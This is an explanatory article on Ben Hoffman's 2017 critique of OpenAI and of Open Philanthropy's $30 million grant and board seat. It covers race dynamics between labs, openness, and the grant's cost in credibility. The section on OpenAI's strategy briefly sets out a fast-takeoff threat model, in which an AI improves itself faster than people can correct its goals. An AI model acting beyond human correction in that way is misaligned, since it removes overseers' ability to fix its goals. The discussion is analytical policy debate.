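# Ben Hoffman's 2017 critique of OpenAI and of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to it

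## The 2017 grant and what it was meant to achieve

In March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he hoped to influence how the laboratory handled the dangers of advanced AI. The following month Ben Hoffman, a former employee of the grantmaker, published three blog posts criticising OpenAI and the deal. Hoffman thought that OpenAI made a catastrophe more likely, and that a funder worried about catastrophe had just given it money and credibility.

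### The two organisations

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 to build safe AI and spread its benefits as widely as possible. In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, Hoffman quotes the launch statement, in which the founders announced that donors including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had pledged $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The charity still exists as the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26 percent of OpenAI's business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*.

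In 2017 most of OpenAI's staff did capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and the lab published the results. Hoffman calls this "capacity" research in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. A smaller group did AI safety research, which tries to make advanced AI do what people intend and not cause a catastrophe. The part of safety research concerned with an AI's goals is called alignment research.

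Karnofsky explained the problem to donors that spring in a talk preserved as Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell NYC Research Event May 22, 2017*. Researchers usually trained a system by giving it a precisely defined goal and rewarding progress towards it. A goal such as "maximise the money in this bank account" is easy to define but could go very badly if the system were powerful enough. Most of what people want is fuzzy, and nobody knew how to write it down as a goal. One experiment got around this by having a person repeatedly watch two clips of a simulated robot moving and pick the better one, until the robot learned to do a back flip that no one had defined for it. The experiment came out of OpenAI, so the laboratory was certainly doing some safety work.

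Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded to find proven, cost-effective charities for ordinary donors. In 2012 GiveWell's founders met Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who wanted to give away a very large fortune in their lifetimes. The new project, first called GiveWell Labs, became Open Philanthropy and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In 2017 it was much smaller, with about 20 staff. It had made AI safety a focus area only the year before, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

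Open Philanthropy's philosophy was "hits-based giving", which Karnofsky compared to venture capital. The funder makes ten big bets, accepting that nine will achieve nothing and counting on the tenth to justify all ten. A failed bet is then worth zero, and a venture capitalist can't lose more than the stake. But a philanthropist who funds a laboratory building a dangerous technology may also do harm, and Hoffman's complaint is essentially that Open Philanthropy did so with this grant.

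### The terms

Open Philanthropy (2017) published a page describing the grant and the reasons for it. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years as general support, which an organisation may spend as it likes. The published terms did not reserve any of the money for safety research. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, and he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, posted a short notice in almost the same words.

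Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might raise, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with people who worked on AI risk full time, such as those at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

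The $30 million grant was large for Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half*, Karnofsky told donors that it had given between $100 million and $200 million in total in 2016, excluding grants to GiveWell's top charities. According to Hoffman, the OpenAI grant was the largest Open Philanthropy had made, with the same exclusion.

### Open Philanthropy's case

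Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

1. Laboratories in industry would be essential to AI safety. They could create a place where people did the research well, give the subject some standing, and help shape policy if transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) looked close.
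2. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted a close relationship with a laboratory that was explicitly working towards transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, fitted best. A third company, Vicarious, might have qualified but published too little for anyone to be confident.
3. A foundation can't make a grant to Google. OpenAI, as Karnofsky put it in New York, was "basically an industry non-profit", so it could take both the money and the director.
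4. Closeness would increase the amount of safety work inside OpenAI, and outside it too, because the subject would gain legitimacy and researchers would see a career in it. Open Philanthropy would also learn about the field and get to know its leading people.

Karnofsky described a problem in his talks that helps explain the fourth step. Senior researchers rarely switch topics, and junior ones are reluctant to enter a field without senior people. Open Philanthropy could address this in universities by paying professors and, later, students. It had no similar way to address it in industry, where it saw the best jobs and most of the prestige. A director who got a famous laboratory to treat safety as interesting work might do more for recruitment than another round of academic grants.

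None of this explains why the grant was so large, a question Open Philanthropy expected readers to ask. It said that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult" and offered some notes instead. It was willing to invest a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. It thought the cause would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then be fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence over events than groups that worked only on risk. Because planning more than ten years ahead seemed close to hopeless, Open Philanthropy valued being in a good position to react more than any particular research project. It often hesitated to supply too much of a grantee's budget, but it was comfortable with its share here because OpenAI had plenty of other funding.

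The argument is coherent, and its central prediction, that OpenAI would matter if AI came soon, was a good one. But the more OpenAI matters, the more harm could come from helping it move faster, and the grant page has no estimate of that harm to compare with the benefits. The page also gives little explanation of how one director who came in once a week would change the direction of a laboratory that mostly worked on other things.

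Karnofsky did address the possible harm in person, at a donor event in June transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017*. An audience member asked whether OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome. Karnofsky conceded that the worry was reasonable and called the grant "a big risky swing". He said the grant was meant less to speed up OpenAI as it stood than to influence what it became, and that its founders had good intentions and had shown they would forgo profit for them. He also rejected the idea of a race between safety research and capabilities research. He thought safety work gets more tractable as powerful AI gets closer, so ten years of pure safety research before any progress in capabilities would be of "quite questionable" value. In his view, most of the value of starting early lay in building a community of people used to thinking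 about the problem.

This conflicts with Hoffman's description of AI safety as work to do *before* rushing ahead to make AI more powerful. Some acceleration by OpenAI is an acceptable tradeoff for a better culture in industry if Karnofsky is right about the order, but not if Hoffman is.

### The disagreement over openness

Open Philanthropy had not always liked OpenAI's strategy. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly to reduce the risk. Open Philanthropy thought this might be right, but that the opposite might be too, for instance if institutions needed to keep major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex blog essay listed among the grant page's sources, argues that openness makes most sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, and much less if an AI could suddenly surpass human level.

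By March 2017 Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements", because OpenAI had since published material more in line with the cautious view. OpenAI's private views may have changed less than its public ones. In an early email that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2024, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, partly for recruitment. Open Philanthropy still expected the two organisations to start from different assumptions. It counted this in the grant's favour, reasoning that discussion is useful between people who share values but not assumptions.

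### Who proposed it, and who knew whom

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant. The choice of unrestricted money and a partnership, instead of a safety project, therefore seems to have been Open Philanthropy's. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter with apparent inside knowledge remembers Altman's attitude as being that OpenAI would love to have Open Philanthropy but would not mind if it declined.

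Before deciding, Open Philanthropy visited the office, talked to OpenAI's leaders and consulted other laboratories, safety organisations and its own technical advisors. Karnofsky said in June that it had discussed the pros and cons at length with FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that was among the first to worry about AI, but he did not say that either had approved. Open Philanthropy also considered giving the seat to an outsider but declined to explain how it had made the choice, according to a reply from its blog that a reader copied into the LessWrong comments on *Effective altruism is self-recommending*.

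Then there are the disclosures. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he married that August, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. (It was a small world all round: Christiano had also been Hoffman's housemate.)

To its credit, Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections itself. The advisory role seems a more serious problem than the domestic arrangements, which people remember better. Open Philanthropy based its judgement that OpenAI was one of the two best laboratories "in large part" on the views of its technical advisors, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. It did not state whether they had recused themselves. The judgement was defensible in 2017, and plenty of people with no connection to OpenAI might have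 agreed with it, but a reader of the grant page couldn't tell how much of it was independent.

### The questions for review

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It named three questions for following up:

- Had the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, and/or to changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
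- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups, in talent and in its chances of making progress towards transformative AI?
- How far did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree on the key issues of AI risk?

The decision on renewal would turn on two more:

- Did OpenAI appear to be "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks of advanced AI?
- And/or was Open Philanthropy's involvement tangibly helping OpenAI to become one?

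These questions are sensible, but they are weak tests of the grant. The answer to the first is yes as long as Open Philanthropy learns something. The second treats progress towards transformative AI as a sign that the grant is going well, which a critic of OpenAI would dispute. None of the five covers the effect on other laboratories. Open Philanthropy also attached no probabilities, although Karnofsky told the New York audience that its staff made forecasts for their grants and kept most of those forecasts private.

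### Hoffman and the three posts

Hoffman blogs at Compass Rose and posts as Benquo on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for years. In *GiveWell*, the last part of an earlier series of posts, he disclosed that he had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy for a year, had left on good terms, and had friends both there and at organisations they funded. The series was critical but hardly hostile, and he thought GiveWell "probably more honest than most people I know". It recommended, among other things, preferring cooperation to control when trying to influence others, so it is not surprising that a purchased board seat bothered him.

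The three posts appeared on LessWrong within three weeks:

- **3 April 2017:** *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* is chiefly about OpenAI's strategy of doing capabilities research and publishing it. The grant gets two short paragraphs.
- **19 April 2017:** *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) is only a few paragraphs long and is entirely about the grant, in particular what Open Philanthropy gave up besides money.
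- **21 April 2017:** *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017) is a long essay on whether GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, had earned the trust they were asking for. A large part of it deals with the OpenAI grant.

The first post has the memorable title and drew 109 comments on LessWrong, compared with 16 for the second. But the first post's main argument hardly depends on Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and the case against the grant is mostly in the other two posts.

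## The argument that OpenAI's strategy raises the risk

In 2017 nobody knew whether the research at OpenAI and DeepMind would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or run out of steam long before. Hoffman argued both cases and concluded that OpenAI did harm in each. If the research does lead there, his argument goes like this:

1. Past some threshold an AI may improve itself faster than people can correct its mistakes. In this "fast takeoff" there is only one chance to get the AI's goals right.
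2. Getting the goals right is hard, and probably harder than making the AI powerful, so anything that makes a team rush lowers the odds.
3. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can afford to stop and check its work. A laboratory with a close rival may not dare.
4. DeepMind had a comfortable lead until OpenAI became a credible competitor.
5. By publishing its results, OpenAI also helps other developers catch up, including some who may care less about safety.

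So however dangerous DeepMind was on its own, OpenAI made it more dangerous.

Hoffman thought it likelier that the research was mostly irrelevant to superintelligence. In that case:

1. Making superintelligence safe will take a different kind of research, such as the work at MIRI and FHI.
2. OpenAI presents its short-run capabilities work as a way to get to safe superintelligence, and is prominent enough to dominate the public image of AI safety.
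3. Donors and researchers who worry about the problem will therefore find OpenAI first.
4. The groups working on the real problem end up with less money, talent and attention.

In this second case, the capabilities research does no direct harm. Hoffman was glad for OpenAI to give it away, but he objected to people calling it safety work.

### Why two careful teams would hurry

On the first branch, a race can start even if both teams are trying to protect the world from each other. Suppose one team fears that another will soon launch a dangerous AI, and skips some safety steps to launch first. The second team notices the rush and trusts itself more than it trusts the first, so it launches its own AI, which is probably safe, before anyone has finished checking it.

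*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled such a race mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

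Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, so the cut also costs it ε/n in extra risk. These balance at s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. With µ = 1 the formula gives:

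| Teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% |

These figures are not forecasts, but the pattern is useful. A lone team has no rival and so no reason to cut corners. Under full enmity, adding a second team raises the risk from zero to 50 percent, while going from five teams to six adds only about 3 percentage points. If enmity is half as strong, adding a second team does not raise the risk.

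When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity. This formula expresses Hoffman's third premise. At full enmity, the leader runs a 20 percent risk of disaster with a lead of 0.8 and an 80 percent risk with a lead of 0.2.

However, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

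People in a laboratory game behaved somewhat like Hoffman's teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The experimenters concluded that opponents' behaviour, early momentum and fear of falling behind could lead players to choose Unsafe, and that the players' appetite for risk was not enough to explain those choices.

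Hoffman wrote that the main problem arises in a fast takeoff, and that with smooth progress people may have plenty of time to correct mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues likewise assume that the first AI is decisive. The argument is weaker without that assumption, but a race still leaves less time for alignment research and draws resources away from it, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. That harm is real, but much smaller than the harm from a single rushed launch that kills everyone.

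### Was there a lead to lose?

The comments weakened the fourth premise the most. On Hoffman's own blog, one reader called a two-party race between DeepMind and OpenAI "a factually inaccurate premise". Facebook, Google Brain (a separate Google laboratory), Microsoft and Baidu all had serious research groups older than OpenAI. If the reader was right, OpenAI was closer to sixth in the field than second. Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled, perhaps because DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was especially good at self-promotion. He added that Open Philanthropy seemed to have made the same mistake.

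Andrew Schreiber agreed that an arms race was brewing but thought DeepMind had done far more to start it. Its AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then won 60 straight games against other professionals. Because Go has enormous prestige in East Asia, Schreiber expected governments there to respond, and he noted that Chinese teams had just taken the top two places in ImageNet, a big image-recognition contest. On LessWrong, another commenter thought the likely racers were secret projects of the American and Chinese governments, and that closing OpenAI would do nothing to stop them. Someone replied that closing it might help, because fewer plausible competitors would find it easier to negotiate or hold a standoff. That seems right, but on this view OpenAI is only one contributor among many.

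Other readers defended OpenAI as a check on Google. One LessWrong commenter thought OpenAI's purpose was to stop any single company from gaining an unstoppable first-mover advantage, and that it was never really meant to solve the alignment problem. In his argument, Hoffman doesn't answer this directly, because he treats DeepMind's lead as time for caution and doesn't consider what DeepMind's owner would do after winning.

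Paul Christiano, who was then working at OpenAI but commenting for himself, made the best version of the point. He agreed that an extra group makes coordination harder, all else equal, but thought a sufficiently well-intentioned one was nearly as likely to help as to hurt. He asked whether Musk, if he believed that Google and DeepMind would act destructively, should really have left them to it and hoped for the best. Christiano suggested that the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well. Hoffman retreated to the second branch of the argument, answering that if OpenAI was not going to be a standout player, its main effect would be "eating up unjustified buzz", which would hurt AI safety more than AI in general.

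A commenter pointed out that Hoffman's history also left out Musk's early investment in DeepMind, before Google bought it. In Hoffman's telling, arguments from people like Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous, Hassabis told him that a Mars colony would be no escape from it, and Musk then founded a rival to DeepMind. The omission doesn't weaken Hoffman's argument, but the investment makes Musk less of an outsider who had panicked about a laboratory he barely knew.

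The court case between Musk and Altman later made many of the founders' emails public, and they count against Christiano's hopes of cooperation. In the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman tells Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly can't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, Musk writes that DeepMind is causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, recalled Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is AI with the general abilities of a human). In the model's terms, Musk, OpenAI's best-known founder, started with e close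 to 1.

The competition began on launch day, when Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Musk told Fortune (2023) that the contest with Hassabis over Sutskever was one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had.

OpenAI was not entirely hostile to its competitors. Brockman had wanted it to enter the field as a neutral group, and in June 2017 a commenter on Hoffman's blog, Aceso Under Glass, pointed out that OpenAI was collaborating with DeepMind on safety. The collaboration was the back-flip experiment that Karnofsky had described to donors. It is only weak evidence against a race between the two laboratories, since laboratories can evidently share a research project while each tries to beat the other.

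### The openness dispute

Others shared Hoffman's concern when he published his critique. Slate Star Codex had already warned that if safety and speed conflict, the most careless person in the world will always be first to take the shortcut.

Some readers defended openness, arguing that outsiders can find bugs in a published design and that a team working in secret leads its rivals to assume the worst and start their own secret projects. Armstrong and colleagues give some support to both sides. They list sharing discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, but they also find that the race in their model is safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities.

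Other readers said OpenAI wasn't very open. Staff had told one LessWrong commenter that they were less open than the name suggested and would hold things back when that made sense. The commenter still thought Gym and Universe, OpenAI's free toolkits for training AI systems, had probably made the world slightly worse by speeding up progress. On the blog, another reader noted that Sutskever and Brockman had both explicitly said they would not release dangerous work. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity". He gave little weight to "winks by insiders" and thought it fair to judge an organisation by its public promises. He reasoned that something is going badly wrong if experts think those promises are harmful and hardly anyone complains.

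The emails support the insiders' account of the facts, but also Hoffman's complaint about ambiguity. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out sent Musk the Slate Star Codex essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour with his email about becoming less open, which accurately summarized the essay's argument, and Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI's leaders had therefore accepted much of the case against publishing everything fifteen months before Hoffman made it. They did not hide this completely, since Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact checker that allowed for withholding dangerous technology later. But they kept the name OpenAI and the reputation for openness, which helped with recruitment.

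Christiano thought publishing made little difference either way, because access to hardware and researchers would matter far more in future than access to the results of 2017. He was mostly right about hardware. But publication did help competitors. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms in its work.

OpenAI did become less open, and its public reply to Musk's lawsuit (OpenAI, 2024) quoted Sutskever's email to show that this had always been the plan. Closing the research addressed Hoffman's fifth premise but not his third and fourth, because the race continues even when research is secret, and secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

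### What happened to the two branches

The methods kept producing progress, which Hoffman had thought the less likely scenario. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now write most of the big AI companies' code. Hoffman's error makes the title of his post more plausible, because the scenario he thought less likely is the one that includes an arms race.

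Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, had little doubt that OpenAI sped up that race. He wrote that people worried about alignment in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race, and that the plan was to let DeepMind go slowly and get everything right, until Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan". Alexander noted that forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which cut the expected time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight (he thought they had overreacted). OpenAI hadn't gained a lasting lead in exchange, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models a few months after its big language models appeared.

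Google's reaction to ChatGPT fits this account. It announced a rival chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and soon merged DeepMind with Google Brain. But Google could not have responded so quickly if it had been far behind. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. Google would very likely have built such systems without OpenAI, though it seems less likely that it would have released them so soon. Nobody knows whether DeepMind would have used a longer lead to be careful, and Hoffman's argument depends on the answer more than he acknowledged.

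The clearest evidence against OpenAI is the laboratories its founders and staff started. Hoffman had worried about one extra laboratory, and they produced at least three, each started by people who didn't trust the previous one. Hoffman had named Dario Amodei as one of the researchers at OpenAI who did real safety work. Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and in a Bloomberg interview summarised in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) he gave distrust and dishonesty as reasons for leaving. Musk left in 2018, saying that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. In 2023 he started xAI, which OpenAI lists as a competitor. By May 2026 DW was naming Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek as OpenAI's rivals in a global race.

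Racing may not have been inevitable once OpenAI existed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the usual assumption that racing is each side's best move whatever the other does, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race. If they are right, the founders had less excuse for racing than Altman's email suggests.

The second branch was a poor forecast of funding. Open Philanthropy considerably increased its AI safety giving from about 2016, according to Timelines Wiki, and there is no sign that OpenAI's fame deprived the field of money. In the blog comments, Sarah Constantin raised a subtler version of the concern. She feared that OpenAI would persuade technical people that safety was much like ordinary machine learning, when the hard part might require whole new fields of mathematics. More funding doesn't resolve that concern, because it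 could all go to the easier problem.

Christiano thought that researchers should try to align machine learning systems before asking everyone to pursue something much harder, and complained that Hoffman had not engaged with this argument. Hoffman admitted that he owed a response. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that MIRI was right that AGI would need qualitatively different safety work. Christiano gave his own approach about even odds of working. Machine learning has since produced powerful systems, so Christiano was working on the right kind of machine, but we don't yet know whether his kind of method will work for a superintelligence.

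### What OpenAI's safety work puts on the other side

Jeffrey Ladish argued in the comments that AI researchers would listen to a lab that made real advances, and that MIRI and FHI could never earn that credibility. Hoffman told another reader, who had made a similar point, that some people would have to do safety research, not just treat the term as prestigious. Some people did this research, and learning from human feedback, the method behind the back flip, was a real advance.

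It was also used to make ChatGPT. OpenAI's best-known contribution to safety therefore helped create the product that set off the scramble, and is hard to count as purely good or purely bad. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) counts even ChatGPT as a benefit, and rates OpenAI's influence on existential risk as positive overall, because helpful but fallible chatbots gave the public something concrete to argue about. Alexander considered a related defence, that alignment researchers learn more from stronger systems, but the researchers he had talked to already had enough to do with the existing ones.

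Later LessWrong users found the balance just as hard to judge. Two threads, from August 2020 and October 2021, link to Hoffman's post. In the first, a former MIRI employee asked whether OpenAI was being compared with a world without its researchers or one where they all worked somewhere else. He thought that OpenAI had improved, partly by becoming less open, and that a larger share of its technical staff than of DeepMind's worked on risk.

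He also explained why people seldom had this argument in public. Those who knew most about OpenAI were closest to it and had the most reason to be careful. Naming three researchers who are making the world more dangerous is much more awkward than naming three who are making it safer. Critics might also hold back for fear of losing whatever influence they had. In the discussion around the 2021 thread, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind wrote that former insiders with a negative impression felt constrained and conflicted. Another participant thought the safety community would lose OpenAI's cooperation if people attacked it carelessly in public. Hoffman had written that he couldn't find anyone willing to defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion, and for much of the next few years it was also hard to find insiders willing to attack it.

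## What the board seat cost and what the money changed

Some people thought that Open Philanthropy had found a bargain. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, so $30 million was only 3 percent of its expected endowment, and it bought a seat on the board. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman argued that the seat was expensive precisely because the price was so low:

1. An organisation with $1 billion on the way has little need of another $30 million.
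2. OpenAI gave up the seat anyway, so it must have been getting something other than money.
3. The obvious candidate is endorsement. If a respected funder of AI safety visibly backs OpenAI, people will take OpenAI for an AI safety organisation.
4. Open Philanthropy therefore paid mainly with its credibility, which doesn't appear in the $30 million.

By Hoffman's count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the other grantees look minor. One commenter was fairly sure that several people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had called the grant a slap in the face to MIRI, which had received about a sixtieth as much.

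Hoffman's argument is weakest where he assumes that OpenAI gave up a lot by granting the board seat. In a later forum discussion, a commenter close to the funder wrote that young organisations normally give seats to their major investors and lose little by it. If so, $30 million could have been a fair price, with no hidden bargain. But Hoffman's conclusion doesn't really depend on this assumption, because a prominent funder's support lends credibility to the recipient whether or not anyone bargained for it.

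### The either-or

Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone connected to both organisations, thought Hoffman was reading social manoeuvres into a deal that had plenty of innocent explanations. One possibility was that OpenAI would have given Karnofsky the seat for free, but charged for it to make it easier to turn other people away. Hoffman thought this was probably mostly true, and saw it as a detail of his own explanation. Another was that the money was for a project that both sides had good reason to keep secret. Hoffman answered that anyone can claim to have secret plans. A third was that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and nobody else could absorb that much. Hoffman replied that, in that case, Open Philanthropy had misdescribed its own grant, because it had written that the main benefits would come from the partnership, not the funding.

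Hoffman replied that most of the charitable explanations people offered him required someone to have misled the public. This is a good reply because, although the scenarios Aceso Under Glass invented do show that other explanations are possible, Open Philanthropy had published its reasons for the grant, and none of those scenarios was among them.

Another commenter, Kelsey, raised objections that mostly didn't depend on confidential information. OpenAI couldn't spend pledged money until it arrived, so $30 million might be a much larger share of its available funds than of its pledges. The grant might also be a trial. If the partnership looked valuable after three years, Open Philanthropy could keep giving $10 million a year or more, so OpenAI could reasonably expect more than $30 million from it.

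Hoffman found the point about pledges plausible but thought it only replaced one problem with another. He argued that if the donation materially scaled up OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had enlarged an organisation that, on the argument of his earlier post, makes AI more dangerous. If it didn't, what OpenAI gained was credibility. As for learning from a trial, he thought a funder who wanted to learn about funding safety research could simply fund some.

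This is a useful way to organise the dispute, but it is less of a dilemma than it looks. A large donation is also an endorsement, so it can give OpenAI both money and credibility. Open Philanthropy expected the benefit to come from Karnofsky's influence, and enough influence could be worth some money and some credibility. Aceso Under Glass argued that if OpenAI increases the risk of catastrophe, supporting it is a bad idea whether or not Open Philanthropy got a good deal. That seems right, and conversely, someone who thinks OpenAI is good for the world will be happy to see it both richer and more respected.

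### Did OpenAI need the endorsement?

Aceso Under Glass asked for evidence that it did. OpenAI had famous founders and was getting all the researchers it wanted, and everyone then assumed it was fully funded. Alyssa, another commenter, couldn't think of anybody who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety.

Hoffman was worried about people who didn't already follow the subject. He imagined someone who, a year later, wanted to put resources into AI safety and was deciding where. That person would see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and take it as an endorsement. They would also see that Open Philanthropy funded MIRI and the other safety groups, and that none of these had spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems. They would conclude that the experts all agreed.

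Ten months later, OpenAI (2018) announced new donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded work on AI risk for years. He cared about AI safety, but he knew the field well enough to judge OpenAI for himself, and there is no sign that the grant influenced him. Hoffman's mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

The commenters also disagreed about whether an endorsement would do harm. One accepted Hoffman's account of the social effects but suspected they might be good, because funding groups more conventional than MIRI could help AI safety look like a serious field. Aceso Under Glass sympathised with the people who had worried about AI before it was respectable and now watched the resources go to latecomers, but thought the latecomers might still be more effective.

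Aceso Under Glass's deeper complaint was that Hoffman treated social reality as the only reality, and assumed without evidence that supporting one organisation devalues the others. Hoffman eventually conceded part of the argument. He would have seen no large hidden downside if OpenAI had wanted Karnofsky's advice and invited him over to talk. But he thought a donation in exchange for a seat suggested that OpenAI valued the advice less than Open Philanthropy did, and that Open Philanthropy was using its support to get the advice heard.

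### From choosing charities to buying control

Hoffman opens *Effective altruism is self-recommending* with a three-year-old whose parents gave her a sticker chart to reward good behaviour. One morning they found her covering the whole chart with stickers, apparently expecting them to be proud. Hoffman thought the effective altruism movement had reached the same stage. In his account, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were treating the trust people had already placed in them as a reason to be trusted more. He called this a confidence game, though he allowed that such games aren't always bad.

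He divided their history into three stages, each of which required more faith in their judgement:

- **Passive funding:** GiveWell chose among existing charities, so it only had to know better than other donors.
- **Active funding:** Open Philanthropy worked out new programmes with its grantees, so it had to judge a plan about as well as a charity's founder could.
- **Buying control:** With OpenAI, Open Philanthropy paid for influence without a specific programme in mind, so it had to know better than the people in charge before it had evaluated any plan.

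Hoffman's main complaint was that nobody had checked the results of one stage before moving on to the next. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach, a charity working on vaccine logistics in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000, and had sent it over $2 million. GiveWell later found problems with the charity's expansion and reasons to doubt the original evidence. But it never published a review of the long-run results, and it still counted the $2 million towards its own impact. The Against Malaria Foundation, another of its top charities, had collected data on malaria cases where it gave out bed nets. GiveWell decided against analysing the data closely, and the charity itself considered the data too poor to show real trends. GiveWell made careful predictions and verified that charities did the work, but afterwards it mostly measured visits to its website and the money people gave on its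 advice.

A reader defended GiveWell by arguing that some effects are too hard or expensive to measure. The reader also thought that Good Ventures, which supplied nearly all the money, was in a better position than the public because it could question the staff directly and would see how most grants turned out within about two years, before it had given a tenth of what it planned to. The reader added that people return to a restaurant because they liked the food, not because of its reviews. Hoffman answered that a diner knows whether the meal was good, while someone who follows a mistaken charity recommendation may never find out.

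For OpenAI, the missing audits seem less important than the change of field. Even a perfect record with bed nets would be little evidence that Karnofsky could steer an AI laboratory. "Control" also overstates what he got. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's tax filings, lists him as one of five directors for 2017.

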